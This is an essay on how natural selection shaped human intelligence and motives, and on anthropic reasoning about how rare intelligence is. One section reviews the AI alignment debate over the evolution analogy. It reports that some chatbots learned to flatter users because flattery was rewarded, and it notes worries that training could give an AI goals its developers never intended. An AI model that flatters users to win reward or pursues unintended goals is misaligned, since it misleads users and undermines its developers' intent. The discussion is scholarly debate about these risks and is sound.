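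It is harder to tell how the variants helped the people who carried them. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* notes that even today, genetic studies of intelligence measure performance that depends on Western schooling. In the same ancient DNA, the predictor of smoking fell by 0.68 of a standard deviation per ten thousand years, nearly as much as the predictor of test scores rose. Selection can't have been acting on smoking for most of that time, because tobacco reached Europe only after Columbus. The variants linked to smoking must have mattered for some other reason, and the same may be true of those that predict test scores.

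One possible reason is diet. The variants that raise predicted schooling, income and test scores overlap heavily with those that lower body fat and other risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so people who carried them may have done better because of their metabolism. Akbari's team also tried to separate the part of schooling that reflects cognitive ability from the part that doesn't. Both parts showed selection, with no significant difference between them. Variants that predict brain volume showed no selection. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* reports no overall sign of directional selection on 104 variants associated with dyslexia in the last 15,000 years.

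Scores also transfer poorly between people of different ancestry. A variant in a score often has no effect itself but tends to be inherited with an unknown nearby variant that does, and how often the two occur together differs between populations. Differences in average score between populations therefore can't be used to infer differences in intelligence. We also can't assume that the West Eurasian trend occurred elsewhere. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) points out that ancient DNA studies of selection have largely been limited to Europe, and begins to extend them with 7,244 people from five regions.

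Even within West Eurasia, selection didn't keep to one direction. The rise in the three predictors had mostly ended by 2,000 years ago. Some single variants became more common and then rarer. One, which greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis, rose from almost zero to about 9 per cent of gene copies between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent, perhaps because the diseases people faced changed. If DeSilva's team is right, brains shrank during the same ten thousand years in which the predictor of test scores rose, so at most one of these measures can be a good guide to how intelligence changed in that period.

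### Selection in living generations

In the twentieth century, by contrast, selection worked against the genetic variants associated with more schooling. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average polygenic score for schooling fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. People with high scores had fewer children and had them later, especially women. The effect remained after the team adjusted for years of education, so it wasn't only due to students delaying having children. Because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, the team thought the full genetic component might be declining two or three times as fast.

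The Icelandic decline of a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade is too small for anyone to notice, but it is fast compared with the ancient rise of 0.63 over ten thousand years, or about 0.0006 per decade. At the Icelandic rate, selection would undo that whole rise in about 630 years. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different scores, and nobody has reason to think that the conditions of twentieth-century Iceland will last for six centuries.

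In Britain, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also found that people with higher scores had fewer children, in both of the generations they could study. This tendency was concentrated among poorer people and those who became parents young. Among people who had their first child at the same age, those with higher scores had slightly more children. The number of children people have therefore seems to depend largely on when they start a family, which can change quickly with wages, housing and contraception.

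Selection can also act differently on men and women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* brings together Estonian and Nordic studies in which better-educated women had fewer children than other women, while better-educated men had more than other men. The two effects may partly cancel out, since sons and daughters inherit most of the same genes. Schooling can also be a poor guide to how selection is acting on genes. In a long-running study in Wisconsin, educated people of both sexes had fewer children, but the genetic predisposition to education reduced the number of children only in men.

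### Test scores that rose and fell too fast

While the Icelandic score was falling, people in most industrial countries were getting better at intelligence tests. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. Test publishers regularly reset the average to 100, which hides the rise, but it appears when people take an old test. The typical gain was about three points per decade. The average score of Dutch military conscripts rose by around 20 points in the thirty years to 1982.

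The breeder's equation shows why selection can't have caused the rise in scores. Suppose a generation lasts 30 years, so scores rise by 9 points per generation, and heritability is 0.5. The parents of each generation would have to average 18 points above the population they came from. That would happen if only the highest-scoring 28 per cent of people had any children, in every generation. Nothing like this happened, and the Icelandic and British studies suggest that selection was, if anything, acting slightly in the opposite direction.

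In several countries the rise later stopped or reversed. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used the test results of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell among those born later. They found both the rise and the fall when they compared brothers. Brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and a younger brother is no more likely than an older one to inherit the genes that favor higher scores. If average scores had changed because some families had more children than others, the change would have shown up only between families.

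Researchers still argue about the causes of the rise in test scores, which may include longer schooling, better health and food, and smaller families. They also argue about how much of the rise reflects greater intelligence. Scores rose a great deal on abstract puzzles but much less on vocabulary and arithmetic, so people may partly have become used to the kind of thinking that the puzzles require. These disputes make little difference to the question of selection, because the twentieth-century rise happened despite a small genetic change in the opposite direction.

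If hominin brains had kept growing at the rate they did between 1.3 million and 300,000 years ago, their average size would have risen from 1,458 cubic centimetres at the end of that period to about 1,660 today. The actual average is around 1,330. Selection probably favoured greater intelligence in our ancestors for much of the last two million years, since it is hard to see how else an organ that uses so much energy could have tripled in size. But that pressure was intermittent, other hominins were not subject to it, and there is no good evidence that it still acts on us.

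## Do people have a drive to become more intelligent?

Even if selection made our ancestors more intelligent for two million years, it needn't have made them want to be more intelligent. Similarly, a squirrel buries nuts in autumn and eats them in winter, but it probably doesn't know that winter is coming. It only has to want to bury nuts. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain how such an instinct evolves. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts were slightly more likely to survive until spring and mate, so the urge spread.

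A squirrel that wanted descendants, and worked out that storing food would help it have them, might do better than one that stores food by instinct. It could choose hiding places it would remember, whereas the few studies of this suggest that squirrels fail to recover 70 per cent or more of their nuts. But it would have to understand how winter, hunger and mating are connected, and its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them had a brain that could do this.

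### Adaptations and contraception

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides turned this into a general principle. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier organisms reproduce. An organism carries out its adaptations in whatever situation it finds itself, and selection can't correct a behaviour that no longer suits that situation. Yudkowsky used the distinction as the title of a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*.

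Taste is an example. People who eat too many calories and too few vitamins go on liking cheeseburgers, because a taste for fat and sugar helped our ancestors, who seldom got enough of either. If tastes changed to match what improves fitness, these people would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

So we can't infer people's motives or adaptations from the number of children they have. Symons (1990) argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that to call a trait an adaptation is to claim that it spread in the past because its design gave it an advantage over the alternatives. By this definition, sexual desire is an adaptation even in a country with very few births.

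Contraception is a similar case. Twenty thousand years ago, a couple's sexual desire led to children who inherited the genetic variants behind it, even if the couple didn't know that sex caused pregnancy. Couples who use condoms today still feel that desire, because it never depended on how many children people expected it to produce.

In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines beings who, unlike humans, care only about fitness. They have sex only to reproduce, and eat only because they have worked out that reproduction requires food. Grandmothers look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they become a net drain on the family.

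Many people do want children, which looks closer to wanting fitness. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that sperm banks have to pay their donors, though a man who wanted to spread his genes should be willing to pay the bank. Few men compete to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to disease without changing its personality. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it. The child would then carry none of its parents' genes, so accepting the treatment would show that the parents wanted a healthy child more than they wanted copies of their DNA. The second example is only a thought experiment, and some parents might refuse.

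Selection may eventually narrow the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes. Where contraception is common, people who strongly want children will tend to have more of them than people who mainly want sex, so any genetic variants that contribute to wanting children should spread. Even then, people would become fonder of babies without wanting to leave copies of their genes.

### From selection to motive

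The same argument applies to intelligence. Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies that learned better, but this doesn't show that the flies wanted to learn better, because any variant that improved a fly's memory could spread whether or not the fly wanted it.

Selection could have raised human intelligence in many ways, for example by adding neurons or lengthening childhood. It could also have changed motives, but a motive spreads only if it changes what people do. People in the Stone Age could have done little to act on a general wish for greater intelligence. They had no schools to attend, and they could get most of the benefit from narrower wishes, such as wanting to know where the deer had gone, to make better spears than their brothers, or to be listened to in an argument.

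That doesn't prove that no such wish evolved. A wish to be cleverer might have made some people practise more, and they might have had more children as a result. People could also arrive at the wish by reasoning. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of this kind of reasoning. Evolution gave people hunger, and the writer worked out that he could satisfy his by opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Similarly, someone who wants money or respect may work out that a sharper mind would help her get it. She would then want intelligence as an instrumental goal, a means to other things she wants, without any evolved drive toward it.

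### The argument over AI training

The gap between selection and motive has become a subject of dispute in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that selection "trained" our ancestors only to pass on genes, yet produced creatures who care about sugar, friendship and music instead. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this also strengthens whatever happens to work. For example, some chatbots seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter their users because users rewarded flattery. A far more capable AI might then pursue goals that nobody intended, and the results might depart as far from its developers' wishes as people's use of contraception does from passing on genes.

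Jacob Cannell replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a leap in ability after which a system's apparent good behaviour no longer holds. Cannell thinks the human case shows the opposite. He scores humans above 10,000 for copying their genes, compared with 1 for a typical species of great ape. He judges by this score, so it doesn't matter to him that people eat for pleasure and use condoms. He adds that if clever species usually lost interest in reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of cities built by extinct intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, and we find none.

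Commenters on the post objected that he was using the wrong score. Selection increases a gene's *share* of the population, which can rise while the population falls. One of them, TekhneMakre, imagined a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but which also makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less for each copy in existence. Suppose, in a species that reproduces without sex, that p is the fraction of individuals who carry the gene:

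- Each carrier leaves 1.2 − 0.3p surviving offspring.
- Each non-carrier leaves 1.1 − 0.3p.

Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. But a population with almost no carriers grows by about 10 per cent per generation, while one made up entirely of carriers shrinks by 10 per cent. The gene will take over and then drive the species to extinction, even though selection has favoured it in every generation.

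Cannell answered that the choice of score makes no difference, since humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, and that selection between groups can work against such destructive genes. He is right that humans have been extremely successful so far. The absence of ruins he cites is weaker evidence, because we know of only one species that has become able to build cities, so we know of no other cases in which the failure could have occurred.

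The two sides are largely answering different questions. Cannell asks whether evolution produced a good result as measured by fitness, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether humans adopted fitness as their goal. They agree on the second question. Cannell writes that evolution did not make humans consciously pursue fitness, and thinks that such a design would probably have failed. A reader commenting on a follow-up dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, wrote that this much should be uncontroversial. Cannell adds that some people have come close to wanting fitness, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines. But a nobleman who leaves everything to his eldest son and sends his daughters to a convent seems more concerned with his family's name than with the number of his descendants.

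Other critics doubt that natural selection resembles AI training closely enough to support the warning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that a generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps, but almost all of what they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the mix of genes remains. AI training keeps what the system has learned from one step to the next.

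*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another reply to the book, compares AI developers to dog breeders. Natural selection favours any trait that leads to more offspring, but a breeder chooses which behaviour to reward and in which surroundings. People bred dogs to get on with people, and most dogs do. The post grants that an extremely intelligent dog might not be safe, because it might replace us with ideal owners who never stopped throwing the ball.

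Breeding is a better comparison than natural selection in one important respect, because developers choose what to reward. The worry about flattery remains, though, since those who rewarded it thought they were rewarding helpfulness. Breeding, like natural selection, can also produce a trait without producing a desire for it. For example, breeders have produced tiny dogs without making them want to be small.

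### Did drifting goals limit human intelligence?

*Human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, hypothesizes that greater intelligence might reduce fertility, and so limit its own evolution, if it weakens the influence of evolved goals.

Human children acquire abilities more slowly than most young animals, but end up with far greater ones. An earlier post, *AI self-improvement is possible*, suggests this is because a child's brain spends those years improving itself, instead of simply learning which actions bring rewards. But, the argument goes, a mind that reworks itself for longer has more opportunity to end up with goals different from the ones that selection favoured. At some point, the changed goals reduce the number of offspring by more than the greater ability increases it, and selection stops favouring further self-improvement.

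The later post rejects one rival explanation, that high intelligence needs an unusually exact set of genes, which mutations keep disrupting. Its reason is that very intelligent people's minds vary widely instead of converging on a single type. Some can't picture objects or remember faces, for instance. That leaves drifting goals as the only explanation it presents as plausible.

This argument by elimination is weak because it rules out only one alternative. Energy, slow growth and the danger of dying before reproducing could also have limited human intelligence without any change in people's goals. The post also overstates the objection to the rival explanation, since exact genes could be necessary for many different kinds of intelligent mind.

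The hypothesis predicts that safe places with plenty of food will have longer childhoods, a one-time rise in average intelligence, and then either fewer births or more people obsessed with their hobbies. Rich countries fit this prediction fairly well, as the post cautiously notes. But they would also fit it if schooling improved test scores and raised the income parents give up to spend time on children, which is roughly how Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the British data. A better test would be to compare siblings with the same schooling and income, and see whether the more intelligent ones care less about having children.

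If the hypothesis is right, selection should have worked against a strong wish for ever greater intelligence, because people with that wish would have spent their years improving their minds instead of raising children. This is a speculative reason to expect that people have no drive directed at becoming more intelligent.

### Curiosity and the wish to know

Curiosity is the best-supported candidate for an evolved motive related to intelligence. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys repeatedly took apart a puzzle made of metal latches, even though they got no food for it. Young mammals of many species also practise chasing, climbing and fighting through play, long before they need these skills.

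Animals will seek information that they can't use. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) let thirsty monkeys choose between two coloured targets a few seconds before a drink of water. One target was followed by a symbol that showed whether the drink would be large or small, and the other by a symbol that meant nothing. The choice had no effect on the amount of water, but the monkeys strongly preferred to find out early. Dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information, which suggests that the brain treats information partly as a reward in itself.

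People behave similarly. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) asked them trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing voice. To see an answer, participants had to spend one of a limited number of tokens or wait. The more curious they had said they were, the more often they paid. (The answer is the violin.)

Curiosity, however, is a wish to know something, not a wish to be better at finding things out. Someone who wonders about the instrument is satisfied once a friend tells her that it is the violin, even though her reasoning hasn't improved. A person who wanted greater ability would be disappointed to be given the answer, like a crossword enthusiast whose husband reads out the solution.

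Curious people tend to learn more, which may make them more capable over the years. Curiosity may have spread for that reason without being a desire for greater ability, much as sexual desire spread because it leads to children but isn't itself a desire for children.

A motive for mastery comes closer to a drive for intelligence. The psychologist Robert White argued in 1959 that animals and children have a basic motive to deal effectively with their surroundings. A toddler who has just learned to open a cupboard will open it twenty times, and an adult may spend years trying to raise her chess rating. Both want to get better at something, but a chess player usually wants to get better at chess and may have no interest in getting better at tax law. Intelligence is an ability that works across many kinds of task, and wanting to improve at one task after another isn't the same as wanting to improve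 that general ability.

### The unpleasantness of thinking

If people had a strong drive to improve their minds, we might expect them to enjoy thinking. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies to find out whether mental effort feels bad. The studies covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including students, soldiers, health workers and amateur athletes. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was and how frustrated or annoyed it made them feel.

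Effort and negative feeling were strongly connected. Each additional point of effort was associated with a 0.85-point rise in the average rating of negative feeling. University education, experience, feedback and control over how to do the task made no significant difference. Of the 15 features the team examined, only the continent mattered. Effort was somewhat less unpleasant in studies in Asia than in those in Europe and North America, but it was still unpleasant.

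The average rating of negative feeling was only 34.6 out of 100, so these results don't mean that people were miserable. The team compared averages between tasks, so it can't rule out that some other feature of the harder tasks made them unpleasant. However, adjusting for ten possible features left the result almost unchanged.

Millions of people play chess for fun, which seems to conflict with the view that thinking is unpleasant. David and colleagues suggest that these people enjoy chess despite the effort, because they value winning and feeling competent more than they dislike the effort. They offer the same explanation for people with a high "need for cognition", a tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Psychologists measure this tendency with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve." These people may value success more than others do, or succeed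 more often, but still dislike the effort itself. The team proposed this explanation after seeing the results and can't test it with the data they have.

Axel Grund, Julian Roelle and Sebastian Schmid disagreed in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026). They argued that the questionnaire's item on effort measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone thinks, and difficult tasks unsurprisingly frustrate people. They also doubted that the studies included thinking that people had started for their own reasons, which theories of intrinsic motivation predict feels better as it becomes more intense.

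Other experiments support part of this criticism. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* separates the effort a task requires from the effort a person chooses to give. Participants tended to feel bad about the required effort and good about the chosen effort. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, which used a difficult memory task, changes in effort and discomfort had a correlation of 0.46, so each accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do the task again, but effort did not.

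People can also learn to like effort. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) rewarded some of their 194 participants according to how hard they worked on a mental task. They then gave everyone a task with no reward and recorded activity in the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth in a smile. This muscle responded more strongly after effort in participants who had earlier been rewarded for trying hard. The brief response is a modest sign of pleasure, though it doesn't rely on self-report.

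People generally seem to dislike mental effort that a task forces on them, but they sometimes enjoy effort that they choose or that has been rewarded before. *Bumpy ride ahead* describes an earlier experiment in which people, under some conditions, preferred physical pain to more thinking. Neuroscientists don't agree on why mental effort feels unpleasant (Otto, 2026). It may be because thinking hard about one thing keeps people from doing something else, or because it puts a biological burden on the brain.

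None of this directly measures whether people want to be more intelligent, because effort is only a means to that end. Many people would like to be stronger but hate going to the gym, and a hungry man may dislike climbing the tree where the fruit is. Dislike of effort therefore doesn't show that people lack the drive, but it does suggest that any such drive is often too weak to make them put much effort into becoming more intelligent.

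### Would people accept intelligence without the effort?

Surveys about enhancement can show whether people want to be more intelligent when it would take little effort. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a computer chip in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Thirteen per cent thought its widespread use would be good for society, and 56 per cent thought it would be bad. Nearly four in five said they wouldn't want the chip themselves.

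If people had a drive toward intelligence as strong as hunger, more of them would presumably have said they wanted the chip. But those who refused may have objected to the surgery or to the company that would make the chip, rather than to becoming more intelligent. In the same survey, about half said they would want gene editing to reduce their baby's risk of serious disease, so many people accept unfamiliar technology when they care enough about what it does.

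Parents may want greater intelligence for their children even if they don't want it for themselves. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked 6,823 Americans whether they would use three services to improve their child's chance of getting into a top-100 college. Sixty-eight per cent said they would be more likely than not to use coaching for the entrance test, 38 per cent to screen embryos with polygenic scores and choose between them, and 28 per cent to edit an embryo's genes. In a later American survey by Rémy Furrer and colleagues (2024), about three-quarters approved of screening embryos for physical illnesses, but only a little over a third approved of screening for behavioural traits.

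If the 38 per cent did as they said, embryo selection could become common among people who can afford it. But the question was about college, and places at the best colleges are limited. If every child became equally more intelligent, no child's chance of admission would improve. Parents may therefore want their child to be more intelligent than other children without caring how intelligent children are in general.

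Some people want greater intelligence for a particular purpose. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* describes the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years trying to work out how to prevent AI from destroying humanity and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough. He now hopes that more intelligent humans might succeed. His motive is very strong, but he wants greater intelligence in order to keep people alive, and that reason would disappear if someone solved the problem.

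### Intelligence as a considered value

People can also come to value intelligence by thinking about it. A smoker's craving for a cigarette is a drive. If she thinks about what matters to her and wishes she didn't have the craving, that wish is a considered value. Similarly, someone may feel no urge to improve her mind, yet readily agree that it would be good to understand more.

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) relies on values of this kind. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. It should then act where those wishes agree, rather than simply do what people ask for. The proposal treats more knowledge and faster thinking as improvements that people would accept in an adviser or in a better version of themselves, but it doesn't require natural selection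 to have given anyone a desire for them.

It does assume that people would stand by the conclusions of their more intelligent selves, which is open to doubt. A devout villager might reasonably fear that a version of himself who thought a thousand times faster would lose his faith, and he might not regard that person's wishes as his own. Asking the faster thinker whether the change was good wouldn't settle the matter, because he would be judging with the mind whose value is in question.

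We would expect an evolved drive to appear in young children everywhere, without teaching, and to persist when nobody praises or pays for it. A value people reach by reflection should depend more on education and argument, and differ between people who have thought about different things. Curiosity and the pleasure of mastering a skill fit the description of a drive quite well. The wish for greater general intelligence looks more like a value reached by reflection, though researchers have mostly studied related motives. To test this well, they would have to ask children and adults in many societies what they wanted to be better at, and why.

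Valuing intelligence isn't a mistake just because selection didn't aim at it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about love and beauty, which they consider by-products of selection for something else but no less precious. But a value's origin affects how it can change. An evolved drive would take many generations to fade, while people can abandon a value they hold on reflection within a lifetime if someone persuades them that a more intelligent world would be worse.

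## Does our own existence show that evolution tends to produce intelligence?

Our own existence does not by itself show that evolution tends to produce intelligence, because only an intelligent species can consider the question. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one universe where intelligence arises on most planets with life and another where it arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both universes, all observers find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet.

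In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) illustrates the mistake with a story about a barn. Wheat is disappearing, and the main culprits are either mice or rats. The owner sets a trap and catches a mouse, which looks like good evidence that mice are the main culprits. Then he remembers that the trap is too small for a rat. Unless mice were very rare, he would have caught a mouse first whichever animal was eating most of the wheat, so the catch doesn't help him decide. Similarly, the first planet that anyone can study is their own, and it will have life whether life is common or rare.

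Carter introduced the term "anthropic principle" for this kind of reasoning in 1974. He later regretted the name because it suggests that the principle applies only to humans, and he thought "self-selection principle" might have been better.

The bias affects only what observers need to exist. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. Suppose that sonar evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers, and that both possibilities seem equally likely. Once we discover bats, the second becomes a hundred times as likely as the first, because we could have existed on a planet without bats. We can't make the same inference about intelligence, because we couldn't have existed on a planet without it.

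### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main positions with an example they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in separate rooms, numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and are in one of the rooms, and you then learn that its number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

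The *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group among which you count yourself. Here that group is everyone in the rooms. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely, because there would be people in rooms either way. But if the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. So the low number favours heads:

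P(heads | rooms 1 to 10) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails would produce a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your number, you should think tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

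| Probability of heads | SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you see that it is 10 or lower | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, your room number is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at one half. There is no generally accepted rule for choosing the class. Under SIA, the choice makes no difference, because widening the class makes a hypothesis more probable by adding observers and less probable by the same factor, since a smaller share of them are in your situation.

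Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random listener if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. A listener whose phone rings should suspect tails. Supporters of SIA think existing is rather like getting the call. But it is not obvious that the two cases are alike, because a listener who isn't called can notice that, while a person who is never created can't notice anything.

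In another argument, everyone in the rooms bets on tails at even odds before seeing their number. A thousand people win if the coin lands tails, and only ten lose if it lands heads. SIA therefore fits someone who counts bets, because most bets on tails win, while SSA fits someone who counts tosses, because the coin still lands tails only half the time.

### Certainty without biology

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence doesn't favour either universe, because all such beings in both come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the universe where intelligence evolves easily becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the universe where it's hard, since it contains about that many times as many observers like us. Other evidence could hardly change this conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biologists had found evidence that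 made the hard universe a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't so hard to evolve.

SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would find that their planet took 4.5 billion years to produce them, as ours did. And if civilisations were common and could cross space, one of them might have settled the Earth before we evolved, or we might see signs of them. Shulman and Bostrom think a supporter of SIA would explain why we see no other civilisations by supposing that they destroy themselves or can't travel between stars, because either explanation allows there to be many observers like us. SIA also makes it much more probable that we are living in a computer simulation,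 since simulated people could vastly outnumber everyone else.

Shulman and Bostrom grant that some people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about the world almost without looking at it. A worse consequence of SIA is that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, mention a theory that every planet has 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ copies of itself on "other planes". There is no reason to believe this theory, but it includes so many observers that a supporter of SIA would find it hard to reject.

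A reader of Shulman and Bostrom's paper replied on LessWrong that the problem is careless handling of infinity, not SIA. That may answer the first case, but not the second, where the number of copies is finite.

### Carter's coincidence

People who reject SIA need evidence from biology or astronomy, and Carter found some in the timing of human evolution. He estimated that life on Earth had taken about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and that the Sun would burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. The first figure depends on how complicated living things are and the second on how weak gravity is. Carter saw no direct connection between them, so he was surprised they were so close.

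He then asked how long a planet like ours would take, on average, to produce a civilisation if it stayed habitable indefinitely. The average might be much shorter than the life of the Sun, about the same, or much longer.

If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. Shulman suggests imagining that intelligence had appeared in the first 1 per cent of the Earth's habitable period. That would have been very likely if intelligence were easy to evolve and very unlikely if it were hard. It actually took about four-fifths of the period, which is evidence that intelligence isn't very easy to evolve.

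Carter set aside the second possibility as too much of a coincidence. For all anyone knew, the average could have been anywhere from a million years to a trillion trillion years, and only a small part of that range is near 10 billion.

That left the third possibility, that a civilisation takes much longer to evolve, on average, than a star lasts. In that case, nearly all planets become uninhabitable before they produce one. The few that produce one in time are unlikely to do so especially early, so they will usually have used up much of the time available, as the Earth has. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably extremely rare.

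Carter also estimated how quickly selection could work if it kept pushing in one direction. In a large population, a variant that gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage can become common within a few thousand generations, and sexual reproduction lets many such variants spread at once. Major changes in humans could therefore take less than 100,000 years. Carter inferred that evolution on Earth had taken "many tens of thousands of times longer" than it would have under strong, steady selection toward humans. This is only a theoretical limit, because it assumes that every change along the way would have been useful in itself. But if it is even roughly right, selection was not pushing toward humans for most of that time. Carter gives the example of a lineage that adapts to life on land and later returns to the sea.

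### Why hard steps look alike

Carter supposed that a civilisation can arise only after several hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom explain what this implies with an example from the economist Robin Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy* (1998). Someone has an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Almost everyone who tries will fail, but we hear only about those who succeed.

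In one successful attempt, the times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took roughly their usual time. The three hard ones took similar times, although one of them normally takes a hundred times as long as another. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the attempts we heard about.

Geologists have found signs of life from soon after the Earth became habitable. Hanson points out that this needn't mean life starts easily, though many people take it that way. Even if the origin of life is extremely improbable, on the rare planets that produce observers it must happen early enough to leave time for them to evolve.

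The mathematics is short. Suppose a step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in any billion years. The chance that it happens within t billion years is then about λt. If n such steps are necessary, the chance that all of them happen by time t is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ

(If the steps have to happen in a fixed order, we divide this by 1 × 2 × … × n, which doesn't depend on t.) Now suppose we know that all the steps happened by time T, when the planet becomes uninhabitable. To find the chance that they had already happened by some earlier time t, we divide the expression for t by the same expression for T. The λs cancel:

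P(finished by t, given finished by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

So the timing is some evidence of how many steps there were, since more steps make an early finish less likely, but not of how hard they were.

Carter thought evolution on Earth had 10 billion years in total. Later climate research cut this considerably, because the Sun is getting brighter and will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion years. With 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, t/T is 0.8. If there were seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours.

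| Hard steps | Chance of finishing this early, on Carter's dates (4 of 10 billion years) | On later dates (4.4 of 5.5 billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 41% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 21% |
| 12 | 0.002% | 7% |
| 20 | about 1 in 90 million | 1% |

Carter's own dates allowed only one or two steps. This surprised him, because the fossils seemed to show a steady advance toward humans, with a new step roughly every hundred million years. He decided that many of these apparent steps had been unnecessary. For example, he saw no reason why a civilisation couldn't have arisen among egg-laying animals rather than placental ones. He concluded that the evolutionary ladder was largely an illusion, and that if people had wings, they would think wings essential for any advanced form of life.

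The later dates weaken this argument against the ladder because they allow for more steps. If there are n steps in a total of T years, the time left after the last step is on average as long as the time between steps, or T/(n + 1). With four steps and 5.5 billion years, that is 1.1 billion years, the same as the time the Earth is supposed to have left. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that other researchers have estimated four steps, or five or six, and that one found the timing compatible with even twelve. But a hundred steps would still be very hard to believe, because the chance of finishing this early would be about one in five billion.

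Several hard steps are also unlikely to have come close together at the end. If there were seven, and the last was the origin of human intelligence, the other six would have fallen at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the last six million years would be about 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

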